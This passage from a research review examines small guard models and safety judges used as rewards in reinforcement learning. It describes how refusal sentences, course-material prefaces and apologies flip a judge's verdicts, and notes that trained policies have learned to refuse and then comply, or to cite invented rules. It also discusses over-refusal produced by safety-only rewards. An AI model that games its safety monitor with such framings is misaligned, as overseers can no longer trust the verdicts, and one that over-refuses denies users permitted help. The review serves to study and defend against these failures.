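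The two Nemotron guards, which barely distinguish refusals from controls, were trained on Aegis2 data. That data includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers that offer other help, explain the danger or change the subject. This variety may explain the result, because it makes a refusal phrase a less useful shortcut for recognizing safe answers. The explanation is plausible but untested, since Feng and colleagues did not train the same model on each kind of data, and the guards differ in other ways too.

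In reinforcement learning, a guard with this shortcut would push the policy towards answers that refuse and then comply. When the guard wrongly passes such an answer, the update can reinforce all of it, including the harmful instructions. A genuine refusal would earn the same reward, so the outcome also depends on how often the policy writes each kind of answer and what else earns reward. This mechanism is an inference from the test results, but at least one policy trained against a guard has learned to open with a refusal and then comply.

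A guard's separate refusal label offers little protection. The refusal sentences made WildGuard change its label from compliance to refusal on 51.5% of the harmful answers. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, the refusal label changed in fewer than a fifth of the cases where the harm verdict flipped, so the two labels are only weakly related.

### Repairing the shortcut

Feng and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guard. They attached an on/off switch to each attention head and each feed-forward neuron, the two main kinds of component in these networks. An optimiser then searched for settings where the switched-on components reproduced the guard's correct outputs and the switched-off ones, run on their own, reproduced its mistakes on refusal phrases. The search normally used 300 answers on which a refusal had flipped the verdict, plus 150 ordinary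 refusals and compliant answers to preserve normal behaviour. Finally, they permanently set the switched-off components to zero, removing between 0.7% and 8.6% of all the components, depending on the guard.

Across the seven repaired guards, the mean detection failure rate on WildGuardTest fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Mean F1 for harm dropped by only 0.3 points, and the mean share of harmful answers flagged rose from 71.6% to 76.7%. The repair also worked on refusals in the middle or at the end of an answer, although the optimiser was given only refusals at the start. Both attention heads and neurons seem to matter. In WildGuard, switching off attention heads alone left the detection failure rate at 16.0%, while switching off neurons alone brought it to zero but cut F1 from 75.9 to 41.6.

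GuardReasoner improved least, perhaps because its verdict follows a long written argument. The results for all the repaired guards call for caution, because the tests used the same three refusal sentences that were used to find the components. Before the repair, going from three sentences to six raised the smaller GuardReasoner's rate from 21.7% to 28.1%, and a policy can try far more than six during training. The repair needs access to the weights, so a team can apply it to an open judge but not to a commercial one.

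### Prefaces, disclaimers and apologies

Framings other than refusals can also change a judge's verdict. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) put fixed sentences before or after 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals and compared the verdicts of eight judges. A preface presenting the text as university course material flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct "unsafe" verdicts, and a token refusal flipped 8.3%. Sentences that only changed the tone, such as a disclaimer or a show of ethical reflection, flipped 1.7% on average.

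Asking the judge again does not help, because when the researchers scored each answer with the course preface three times, the verdict flipped every time for 11.9% of the answers. A closing warning, by contrast, made Llama Guard 4 stricter. It changed the verdict to "unsafe" on 16 harmful answers the judge had missed, and changed none from "unsafe" to "safe". The course preface flipped the verdict on about a third of the answers about privacy and disinformation but on none about malware, possibly because a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code.

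Added sentences had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. None changed more than 1.2% of its verdicts, which is less than the 1.5% that differed between identical runs. Instructing GPT-4o-mini, a closed general model, to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content cut the effect of the token refusal from 19.9% to 1.7%. Zhou and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 in its own fixed format, so they did not test whether such instructions would help a small guard.

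Lim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Reliable to Expressive*, found the same weakness in unaltered answers. They examined 46 cases that their own 12-billion-parameter judge got right and at least two of four general models, with roughly 8 to 14 billion parameters, got wrong. In 32 of them the answer was unsafe, and the models usually erred by taking a stated good intention at face value. One of these answers gave nearly complete code for an attack on a bank's login system, introduced by a warning and described as educational. All four general models called it safe. The selection favours the researchers' own judge, so the cases illustrate the error but don't show how common it is.

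Apologies strongly affect judges that compare two answers. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) paired each answer with a copy that opened with an apology and asked 11 general models which was safer. The correct verdict is a tie. Llama 3 8B, the only judge clearly in the small range, favored the apologetic copy by a net margin of 48% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo favored it by 97%, while Cohere's Command R favored the original by 49%.

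The effect is smaller when the two answers really differ. In a more realistic test with answers from two models, adding apologies to all of one model's answers shifted its win rate by 12 percentage points with Llama 3 8B as judge and by 6 with the 70-billion version. The smaller model was more sensitive in four of the five families. Llama 3 8B also strongly preferred whichever of two near-identical answers came first, but that cannot affect a judge that scores one answer at a time, as most judges in safety training do. A vote among three judges chosen for their opposing biases reduced these effects but did not remove them.

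Prompted judges can also overrate harm. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), which tests measures of harmfulness, reports that they do this when an answer agrees to help and then says nothing useful. Agreeable wording can therefore raise a harm score, much as apologetic wording lowers it.

A policy trained against such a judge would probably keep some harmful content and add whatever the judge responds to, such as course prefaces for Llama Guard 4 or apologies for Llama 3 8B. None of these experiments trained a policy, so this is an inference. Policies can also go beyond stock phrases, and one has learned to cite usage rules that it made up.

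### Length

Most of the evidence on safety judges suggests that they don't share general-purpose judges' reputed preference for longer answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used a model to lengthen answers without changing their meaning. In the realistic test, this changed win rates by less than 2.5 points for every judge and had no measurable effect for Llama 3 8B. They suggest that earlier studies found a larger effect because the longer answers in those studies also contained more information.

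*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that among refusals of 6 to 95 words, longer ones had slightly higher harm scores (correlation 0.21). One training method produced much longer refusals than another, yet both had the same average harm score after rounding. The study did not vary length on its own, and longer refusals may score higher only because they contain more that a judge can object to.

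If these results carry over to training, a harm judge would do little to reward a policy for writing more, and might slightly reward it for keeping refusals short. A separate reward model for helpfulness could still favour length. This is also inference, and the evidence on small open judges covers only one 8-billion-parameter model and no guard models.

### The judge's own model family

Teams often take the judge and the policy from the same model family, for instance a Qwen guard for a Qwen chat model. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that on general tasks, GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than expected. These estimates try to control for answer quality, since a family's answers may really be better.

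Safety studies have found little of this:

- In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), GPT-4o judged 43.2% of 125 answers from GPT-4.1 harmful, and Claude judged 44.8% harmful. The two agreed on 98.4% of the answers.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of judges passing more answers from their own family.
- *MHSafeEval* (2026), on mental health, had GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini model judge the same simulated counsellors. They agreed about equally often on counsellors from either family, at 60% and 62%.

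All of these judges are closed. The nearest evidence on open judges comes from *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025). SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all of their own families' answers to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 did not count as refusals. They may have been poor at recognising refusals rather than biased towards their own families. For versions of the models with their refusal behaviour removed, several judges made the opposite mistake and counted too few refusals.

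GRPO also cancels the simplest form of family bias, in which the judge gives every answer from its own family the same bonus. All eight answers in a group come from the same policy, so a bonus of 0.05 raises the group's mean by 0.05 and leaves every advantage unchanged. The bonus matters only if it is uneven, or if the training program turns scores into 0/1 rewards and the bonus lifts some answers over the threshold. An uneven bonus would push the policy towards the phrasing most typical of the judge's family, though none of the training runs in these studies tested that.

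### Rewording the safety policy

The judge's instructions can also change its verdict. Weng and colleagues call a judge *policy-invariant* if its verdicts depend on the safety policy's meaning rather than its wording. They set three requirements. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning should not change verdicts. Making the policy more lenient should make verdicts more lenient. Any remaining instability should occur in cases that people also find ambiguous.

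They started from one standard safety policy and had a model rewrite it in several ways: changing the sentence structure, swapping words for synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved the meaning in six respects, including its scope and its exceptions. Judges also give different answers to identical prompts, so the researchers ran each original prompt three times and subtracted that baseline:

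$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P(\text{verdict changes after a rewrite}) - P(\text{verdict changes on a rerun})$$

The table gives the results in percent. The last column is the share of all flips that occurred on clear cases under rewrites with the same meaning.

| Judge | Changes on a rerun | Excess, sentence structure | Excess, synonyms | Excess, exceptions moved | Flips on clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
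| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 31 |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four cheaper judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model, changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than on a plain rerun. Weng and colleagues still give it an overall score of only 0.54 out of 1. The entire deduction comes from the last column, which counts random changes of verdict as well as those due to the rewrite. The excess rates are therefore more informative.

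None of these judges is a small open model, and they reviewed records of AI agents instead of chat answers. Lim and colleagues tested small judges on the same 520 human-labelled answers about finance with three sets of instructions. With one set, the judges decided whether the answer carried out a harmful behaviour, with another whether it broke a stated safety policy, and with the third whether it helped with a financial crime. The table shows accuracy in percent.

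| Judge (billions of parameters) | Harmful behaviour | Breaks safety policy | Helps financial crime | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 75.0 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 24.6 |
| GuardReasoner (3) | 65.2 | 87.3 | 63.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1, general (8) | 77.5 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5, general (14) | 93.1 | 85.2 | 92.9 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3, general (12) | 91.4 | 85.2 | 86.0 | 6.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20) | 92.7 | 92.2 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
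| Lim and colleagues' judge (12) | 94.2 | 94.1 | 94.9 | 0.8 |

These swings are much bigger, but some change is legitimate because the three questions differ slightly in meaning. Financial advice is also hard to judge. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found judges unreliable on it and better on overt harms such as violence.

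Lim and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to ordinary training with one fixed set of instructions, which lets a judge match surface patterns such as polite wording and stock refusals without applying the criteria. To address this, they had GPT-4.1 write a separate list of criteria for each of about 27,000 labelled answers. The original Gemma model had a range of 6.2 points, which fell to 1.4 with training on fixed instructions alone. Mixing in the new lists from the start gave a range of 3.6, but adding them gradually after two rounds of fixed-instruction training gave 0.8. Most of that improvement came from the fixed-instruction training. The main results rest on a single training run.

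A training run normally keeps one wording throughout, so the model being trained would not be exposed to these flips and would move towards whatever boundary that wording produces. The published figures imply that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the safe answers when asked whether they broke a safety policy. Using those verdicts as a reward would probably teach the model to be evasive. When asked about harmful behaviour instead, Llama Guard 3 passed 27% of the unsafe answers, which would leave more harmful content unpunished. Both effects are inferred from the judge's errors, not observed in a trained model.

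### Changing the safety policy

Judges mostly keep to what they learned in training, even when given a different safety policy. Alloula and colleagues tested this with two altered policies. One made all mentions of self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe, and the other made even neutral information on any sensitive topic unsafe. On prompts in four languages, the 13 judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, though the altered policies required changing more than 15%. Deleting the safety policy changed average accuracy by no more than two points, which suggests that the judges had hardly been using it.

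Most small judges could, in principle, follow the policy they were given. When it banned only talk of ball sports, they were more than 95% accurate on a set of texts about sport and other everyday topics. Llama Guard 4 and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron guard did much worse. Training on safety labels may make guards good at the standard task but hard to adapt to a different policy, though the evidence comes from only two models. The judges that agreed best with people were not reliably the ones that adapted best.

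A policy rewarded by such a judge would probably learn the judge's built-in rules instead of the team's. If a team forbids something the judge normally accepts, the policy would have little reason to stop writing it. If the team allows something the judge normally rejects, such as frank fiction about drug use, the policy would keep avoiding it. This is an inference from how the judges behave on fixed text.

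When Alloula and colleagues hid that the task was about safety, by replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2 but keeping the same definitions, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to new rules. This did not always make them more accurate. When they judged answers under the stricter rules, the neutral labels raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe items) from 62% to 69% on one dataset, but lowered it from 68% to 49% on another, about the level of guessing.

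## How is a safety verdict turned into a reward, and what does the model learn from it?

A judge returns a label or a probability, and the developers must then decide how many points each verdict is worth. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter chat model, twice with the same guard but different reward formulas. One version learned to refuse almost every time, while the other rarely refused.

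### Two reward formulas for one guard

Qwen3-4B can reason in writing before it answers, so the guard checks both the reasoning and the answer. The *guard-only reward* is 1 if the guard labels both Safe, and 0 if it labels either Unsafe or Controversial.

The *hybrid reward* adds a second model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2, which scores helpfulness. If *h* is the helpfulness score, the reward is:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\ h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\ h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

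Suppose an unsafe answer, a refusal and a safe, useful answer each have a helpfulness score of 3. The unsafe answer gets a reward of min(−10, 3), or −10. The refusal gets −5, and the useful answer keeps its 3. An unsafe answer can't get more than −10, however helpful it looks. A safe answer can still get a lower reward than a refusal if its helpfulness score is low enough, say −7.

The Qwen team used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The table shows how each formula would treat a group of eight answers to a harmful request, each with a helpfulness score of 3.

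| Kind of answer | Number | Guard-only reward | Advantage | Hybrid reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 3 | 0 | −1.21 | −10 | −0.95 |
| Refusal | 3 | 1 | 0.72 | −5 | −0.02 |
| Safe, not a refusal | 2 | 1 | 0.72 | 3 | 1.46 |

The guard-only reward reinforces refusals and useful answers equally, while the hybrid reward reinforces useful answers and leaves refusals almost unchanged. If the group had contained four unsafe answers and four refusals, the refusals would have had an advantage of 0.94 under either formula. The hybrid reward therefore still teaches the model to refuse when the group contains no better safe answer.

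### What Qwen3-4B learned

The table gives the results without written reasoning, in percent. To measure them, the Qwen team used WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, a general model with 235 billion parameters, as reference judges instead of Qwen3Guard.

| Measure | Before training | Guard-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5 | 99.7 | 86.5 |
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 64.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
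| Refusals, according to WildGuard | 12.9 | 96.6 | 5.3 |
| Wins on Arena-Hard v2 (general chat) | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 19.1 | 19.5 | 18.2 |

The guard-only model must still have answered ordinary questions, since its mathematics score held steady and its chat score fell by only one point.

The 96.6% is probably not the share of harmless requests refused. The test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, and the Qwen team does not say which of them the refusal rate covers. With one answer per prompt, it can't cover the benign ones alone, because no number of refusals out of 210 gives 5.3% (11 would be 5.2% and 12 would be 5.7%). There is also evidence from *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which found that the untrained Qwen3-4B refused none of the benign prompts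 from the same collection, WildJailbreak, though it used a different judge.

The rate therefore probably covers either the harmful prompts or the whole set. If it covers all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only model refused about 2,135 of them, including at least 135 of the 210 benign ones (64%). If it covers only the harmful prompts, it does not measure over-refusal.

Either way, the hybrid model must have answered most harmful requests without refusing, and WildGuard still classified nearly all of its answers as safe. Such an answer might explain a danger or offer a lawful alternative. The model learned to respond this way because its training data contained only harmful prompts, so the refusal penalty applied to requests that a model should refuse under many safety policies. The Qwen team wanted to avoid blanket refusals even for these requests.

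The two reference judges, Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, called 52.5% and 35.3% of answers unsafe before training, and 13.5% and 1.9% after hybrid training. The 11.6-point gap after training does not by itself show reward hacking, because the gap was already 17.2 points before. But the ratio between the two figures rose from about 1.5 to about 7, as one would expect if training had removed mainly the harm that guard models can recognise. The ratio would also rise if Qwen3-235B wrongly flags a steady share of safe answers that engage with a dangerous topic. Human labels on the disputed answers could distinguish between the two explanations.

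### Why rewarding safety alone leads to refusal

A plain refusal is safe whatever the request, but a useful answer to a borderline question always carries some risk that the judge will flag it. If that risk is 10%, a guard-only reward averages 0.9 for the useful answer and 1 for the refusal, so training favors refusal even when most of the policy's useful answers are fine.

Adding harmless prompts does not by itself stop the policy from refusing too often. If the policy refuses a question about cooking, the guard correctly labels the refusal Safe, so it earns the same reward as a proper answer. When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, the policy does not learn to prefer answering, and only a KL penalty counteracts the habit of refusing that it picks up on harmful prompts.

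The size of the effect varies a lot between models. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested plain GRPO on four reasoning models, measuring harmful answers on HarmBench and refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Harmful answers, before and after | Refusals of harmless questions, before and after |
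|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4) | 38.2 → 32.6 | 0.8 → 0.8 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 35.1 → 27.7 | 0.4 → 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (7) | 57.0 → 31.9 | 1.2 → 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (8) | 52.3 → 18.8 | 0.4 → 25.6 |

Models whose harmful answers fell more also showed a larger rise in how often they refused harmless questions. The mechanism predicts this order, but four models are too few to establish a rule.

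### Ways to reward helpfulness as well

One option is to add a second judge for helpfulness, as in the hybrid reward, and combine the two scores. Mu and colleagues added theirs, which works only if the safety score is weighted heavily enough to offset a high helpfulness score. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) multiplies them. Suppose a harmful answer scores 0.1 for safety and 5 for helpfulness, and a refusal scores 1 for both. Adding the scores without weights gives the harmful answer 5.1 and the refusal 2. Multiplying them gives 0.5 and 1, which correctly ranks the refusal higher. But if the judge is unsure and gives the harmful answer a safety score of 0.25, its product rises to 1.25 and it again ranks above the refusal. The Qwen formula avoids this by capping the reward for unsafe answers, though the cap works only when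 the guard identifies them as unsafe.

A refusal penalty is easier to add, because many guards already return a refusal label, but an answer can avoid that label and still be useless. On harmful prompts, the penalty also discourages refusal, the simplest safe answer, so the policy has to find either a safe way to engage or an unsafe answer that the guard fails to flag.

That problem is a reason to reward harmful and benign prompts differently, as Lee and colleagues did with Jev. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3Guard for both parts of such a scheme. On a harmful prompt, any safe answer, including a refusal, earned 1.5. On a harmless prompt about a sensitive topic, a safe answer earned 0.5, plus another 1.0 if it complied with the request, so a refusal earned a third of the maximum reward.

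Their 4-billion-parameter policy had first learned from examples to look up safety rules when it needed them. At that stage its average safety was 96.0% and it refused 16.3% of harmless requests. Reinforcement learning raised safety to 98.9% and cut refusals to 6.0%, about the same rate as the original Qwen3-4B. This is better evidence than the Qwen team's because refusals of harmless prompts were measured separately, but the test still favors the method. The judge that measured the results came from the same guard family as the one that gave the reward. Much of the improvement was also on OR-Bench-Hard, where refusals fell from 47.2% to 6.0%, and the training prompts came from a larger set in the same collection as that benchmark. On XSTest, refusals fell from 13.6% to 7.6%.

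Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, divided the work between two small judges. Llama Guard decided whether answers were safe, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct decided whether the policy had refused a benign request. They sorted prompts into three groups:

- For harmful prompts, the reward depended on safety.
- For benign prompts close to the boundary, it depended on safety and on not refusing.
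- For ordinary questions, the safety judge had no say at all, so its false alarms could not discourage a normal answer.

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses a separate reward model for refusals on benign prompts. Chen and colleagues combined separate rewards with a KL penalty applied only to benign prompts and direct training on safe example answers. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's refusal rate on XSTest fell to 0.4%. Its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench was 20.9%, slightly worse than the 18.8% with plain GRPO. Because the method changed several things at once, the result does not show how much the separate rewards contributed.

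Separate rewards need someone to label each prompt in advance, and a wrong label reverses the incentive. If a harmless chemistry question is marked harmful, refusing it earns the full reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a single context-aware judge that scores answers to harmless, grey-area and harmful prompts. Reinforcement learning still lowered compliance with harmless requests by 10.5% relative to the starting model and raised refusals of harmful ones by 8.3%. Mixing the prompts therefore did not remove the trade-off, even in a model far larger than those in the other studies. A later training stage raised compliance with harmless requests by 9.9%.

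Developers also disagree about whether to penalize unsafe reasoning. The Qwen rewards do so even when the final answer is safe. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead rewards a model for exploring harmful lines of reasoning and, separately, for ending with a safe answer. The resulting model refused harmless requests less often than models with standard safety training, perhaps because it did not have to abandon a question as soon as its reasoning touched on something dangerous.

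### A small judge used during pretraining

Most of these methods start from a finished chat model. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) used a small judge much earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns to continue text from a huge collection of documents. They first trained the judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GRPO to judge safety and quality.

The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model to make the judge's training data. For safety, the model labelled each passage eight times, and the researchers kept only the 3,192 passages whose eight labels all agreed. For quality, the model wrote deliberately worse versions of passages, so the original was known to be better. The judge wrote brief reasoning and a verdict, and received a reward of 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Its accuracy rose from near chance to above 90%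 on both tasks. Passages with unanimous labels are probably easier to judge than average, so the judge may be less accurate on borderline text.

The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model. It was given the start of a document, often an unsafe one, and wrote 16 continuations of 128 tokens each. The judge scored these along with the document's real continuation. Online DPO then updated the policy to make the best-scoring text more likely relative to the worst. Training raised the average safety score across five tests from 76.9 to 91.1. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model used as the reference judge, preferred the trained model's continuations of unsafe text to the original model's 77.7% of the time.

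The researchers also trained the policy from scratch, using a simpler update that learned from whichever text the judge preferred. Safety reached 97.5, compared with 85.2 for ordinary pretraining. But a model trained only on safe rewrites of the documents, with no judge, reached 96.7, so most of the safety gain in that setting came from the rewrites. The judge made more difference to quality, where the win rate on ordinary text rose from 1.6% to 32.4%.

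A model can get a high safety score by writing nonsense. In one comparison run, the researchers trained a model on its own continuations, one per prompt, with no judge to choose between them, and it collapsed into meaningless strings of words and symbols. Its safety score was 99.5, the highest in that set of experiments, because gibberish, like a refusal, contains nothing unsafe. Its quality win rate was 2.0% on ordinary text and 0.2% on unsafe text.

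In training for quality alone, the model trained with the small judge had a 72.1% win rate, compared with 84.3% for the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge. GPT-OSS-120B also measured both win rates, using the same instructions, which probably favours the model trained with it as judge.

### Ties and extreme scores

A reward can be accurate and still teach little if it gives too many answers the same score. When Chen and colleagues used yes/no safety rewards on harmful prompts, half of the groups of eight contained only unsafe answers. If each answer has a probability *p* of being safe, the chance that a group of *G* contains both kinds is:

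$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If each answer has probability *p* of being judged safe, the chance that eight answers include both safe and unsafe verdicts is 99% when *p* is 0.5, but 34% when *p* is 0.05 and 8% when *p* is 0.01. When rewards are compared within the group, identical verdicts give no signal, so the policy gets little guidance on the prompts where it behaves worst.

A uniformly unsafe group can do some damage if the objective includes an *entropy bonus*, a common extra term that rewards variety. Every advantage is zero, so only the bonus and the KL penalty affect the update. The bonus spreads probability more evenly over the answers the policy already gives, all of which are unsafe. Chen and colleagues observed this in training, where unsafe answers to difficult prompts became more diverse but not much rarer.

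Lee and colleagues found that using the judge's probability instead of its label breaks ties. Jiang and colleagues argue that a guard's probabilities are still a poor reward because they are *peaked*, meaning that almost all lie close to 0 or 1. In practice, peaked scores hardly distinguish a mild violation from a severe one. Jiang and colleagues also describe such rewards as effectively non-differentiable, which doesn't matter here because these training methods use the reward as a number and never differentiate it.

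GRPO can make this worse. Suppose seven answers have a reward of 0.999 and one has 0.997. The difference is probably noise, but dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation gives the 0.997 answer an advantage of about −2.47, the same as if it had scored 0 and the others 1. Jiang and colleagues used REINFORCE++, which normalises over a whole batch of prompts, so a tiny difference within one group stays tiny.

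To get more graded scores, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of safety policies that differed only in strictness, requiring it to give the same conversation a lower safety score under the stricter policy. This also improved the model's *calibration*. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives a 0.8 chance of being safe are safe. On one test, the model's calibration error was 0.017, compared with 0.119 for Llama Guard 3. However, a judge can be perfectly calibrated without giving graded scores, for example by giving every safe answer 1 and every unsafe answer 0.

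They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model under five safety policies, such as one for a film production company. With REINFORCE++, the new reward model produced safer and more helpful models than Llama Guard 3 did in all five cases. It also produced more helpful models than a prompted Llama-3.1-8B did (4.80 against 3.61 on average), but less safe ones (0.81 against 0.90).

These results only partly support the argument about peaked scores. Llama Guard 3 is also bad at following unfamiliar safety policies, which alone could explain its poor results. The models trained with it were more helpful than those trained with the prompted model, so its peaked scores did not cause the worst over-refusal in this experiment. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the trained models learned to exploit their reward model.

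### Does better judgement give better policies?

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical and science questions, not on safety. Their judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. Each judge checked an answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers trained policies with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters and used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge.

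The *tie rate* is the share of answer pairs in a group with equal rewards. If six of eight answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, or 53.6%. The *uniform-group rate* is the share of groups in which every answer has the same reward. With a single yes/no verdict, the tie rate for eight answers is at least about 43%, which occurs when the verdicts split evenly. With several criteria, tie rates were 26% to 38%, and only 3% to 8% of groups were uniform.

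Asking the judge to check all the criteria in one call takes less compute, but it badly affected the smaller judge on science questions. For one policy, the share of groups in which every response got the same reward rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. GPT-OSS-20B was affected much less.

The researchers also replaced true/false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings, and policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 23% of the time if the comparisons were independent. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they made the judge less accurate in all four of its settings. The less accurate version of this judge therefore usually trained the better policy.

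Fewer ties did not reliably help either. When GPT-OSS-20B judged medical answers without writing an explanation, 38.8% of the larger policy's groups were uniform, compared with 6.2% when it wrote an explanation first. Training with either kind of verdict gave the larger policy almost identical test scores, at 0.262 and 0.261 on one test and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that accuracy counts every error, while GRPO cancels errors that shift all the rewards in a group equally, just as it cancels a uniform family bonus. But an error on only one answer changes the advantages of the whole group.

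## Does training against a guard model remove harm or move it where the guard does not look?

A policy can earn more reward either by writing fewer harmful answers or by writing more of the harmful answers that the judge mistakes for safe ones. Lee and colleagues, whose training step was the example in the first section, measured which happens. Their main judge, Jev, is a commercial model, and only two of their 23 training runs used an open judge, WildGuard.

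Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, describes Jev as a model that picks from a fixed set of answers, gives each one a probability and never writes text. TypeSafe, the company behind it, promises well-calibrated probabilities. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) tested models of this kind on six datasets and concluded that a team can't rely on that promise for a new task and has to check the probabilities on its own data.

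### The design

Each 300-step run on the Llama or Qwen policy took about six hours on one GPU and updated only a small set of added weights. Lee and colleagues ran each main set-up with two random seeds. The set-ups differed mainly in how they rewarded answers to harmful prompts:

- The *probability reward* is one minus Jev's harm probability.
- The *yes/no reward* is 1 if that probability is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Only the Llama policy had this one.
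- With *delegation*, GPT-4o-mini gives a yes/no verdict on the answers Jev is unsure about, and Jev's probability decides the rest.
- In another set-up, GPT-4o-mini gives a yes/no verdict on every answer to a harmful prompt.
- A fifth set-up keeps the probability reward and adds a helpfulness score from Jev on harmless prompts.
- The last replaces Jev with WildGuard's probabilities, again only for Llama.

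On harmless prompts, all six penalised refusals.

The researchers organised their checks as a four-stage protocol for any judge that returns probabilities.

| Stage | What the team checks | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | wording of the judge's questions, confidence threshold | lowest threshold at which confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled answers |
| Offline | direction of the judge's errors, effect of added sentences, overlap with other guards | no fixed pass mark |
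| During training | amount of harm that the judge passes with confidence | a significant fall passes, a significant rise fails, anything else goes to people |
| Human audit | whether the passed answers are really harmful | no fixed pass mark |

Only the first rule was fixed in advance. The others came from the study, so its results illustrate those rules but do not test them.

### Confident misses before training

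A judge's *confidence* is its harm probability or one minus that probability, whichever is larger. An answer with a harm probability of 0.04 passes with a confidence of 0.96. A confident miss is a harmful answer that the judge passes with a confidence at or above a threshold. Jev's threshold from the first stage is 0.93, so its confident misses are harmful answers with a harm probability of about 0.07 or less.

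The offline stage used WildGuardTest. Removing the items used to set the threshold left 267 harmful answers. Jev gave confident "safe" verdicts on 30 of them (11.2%) and made no confident false alarms. At its threshold, 19.4% of its verdicts on all answers were uncertain. To compare it fairly with two open guards, the researchers also treated the least confident 19.4% of each guard's verdicts as uncertain, then repeated the comparison with 30%.

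| Judge (billions of parameters) | Confident misses, 19.4% uncertain | Confident false alarms, 19.4% uncertain | Confident misses, 30% uncertain | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (undisclosed) | 30 | 0 | 15 | 0.014 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 29 | 4 | 20 | 0.049 |
| WildGuard (7) | 33 | 1 | 26 | 0.056 |

At 19.4%, the three judges miss harm about equally often. Widening the uncertain range halves Jev's confident misses but removes only a fifth of WildGuard's, so WildGuard's misses tend to be more confident.

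Of the 30 answers labelled harmful that Jev confidently called safe, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors were independent, each guard would have missed only three or four of them. Some of the overlap could come from the labels, since the people who labelled this dataset often disagreed about harm. A borderline answer labelled harmful would count as a miss for every judge that called it safe.

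A stricter threshold of 0.99 would reduce Jev's confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful answers, but it would also make 63% of all verdicts uncertain.

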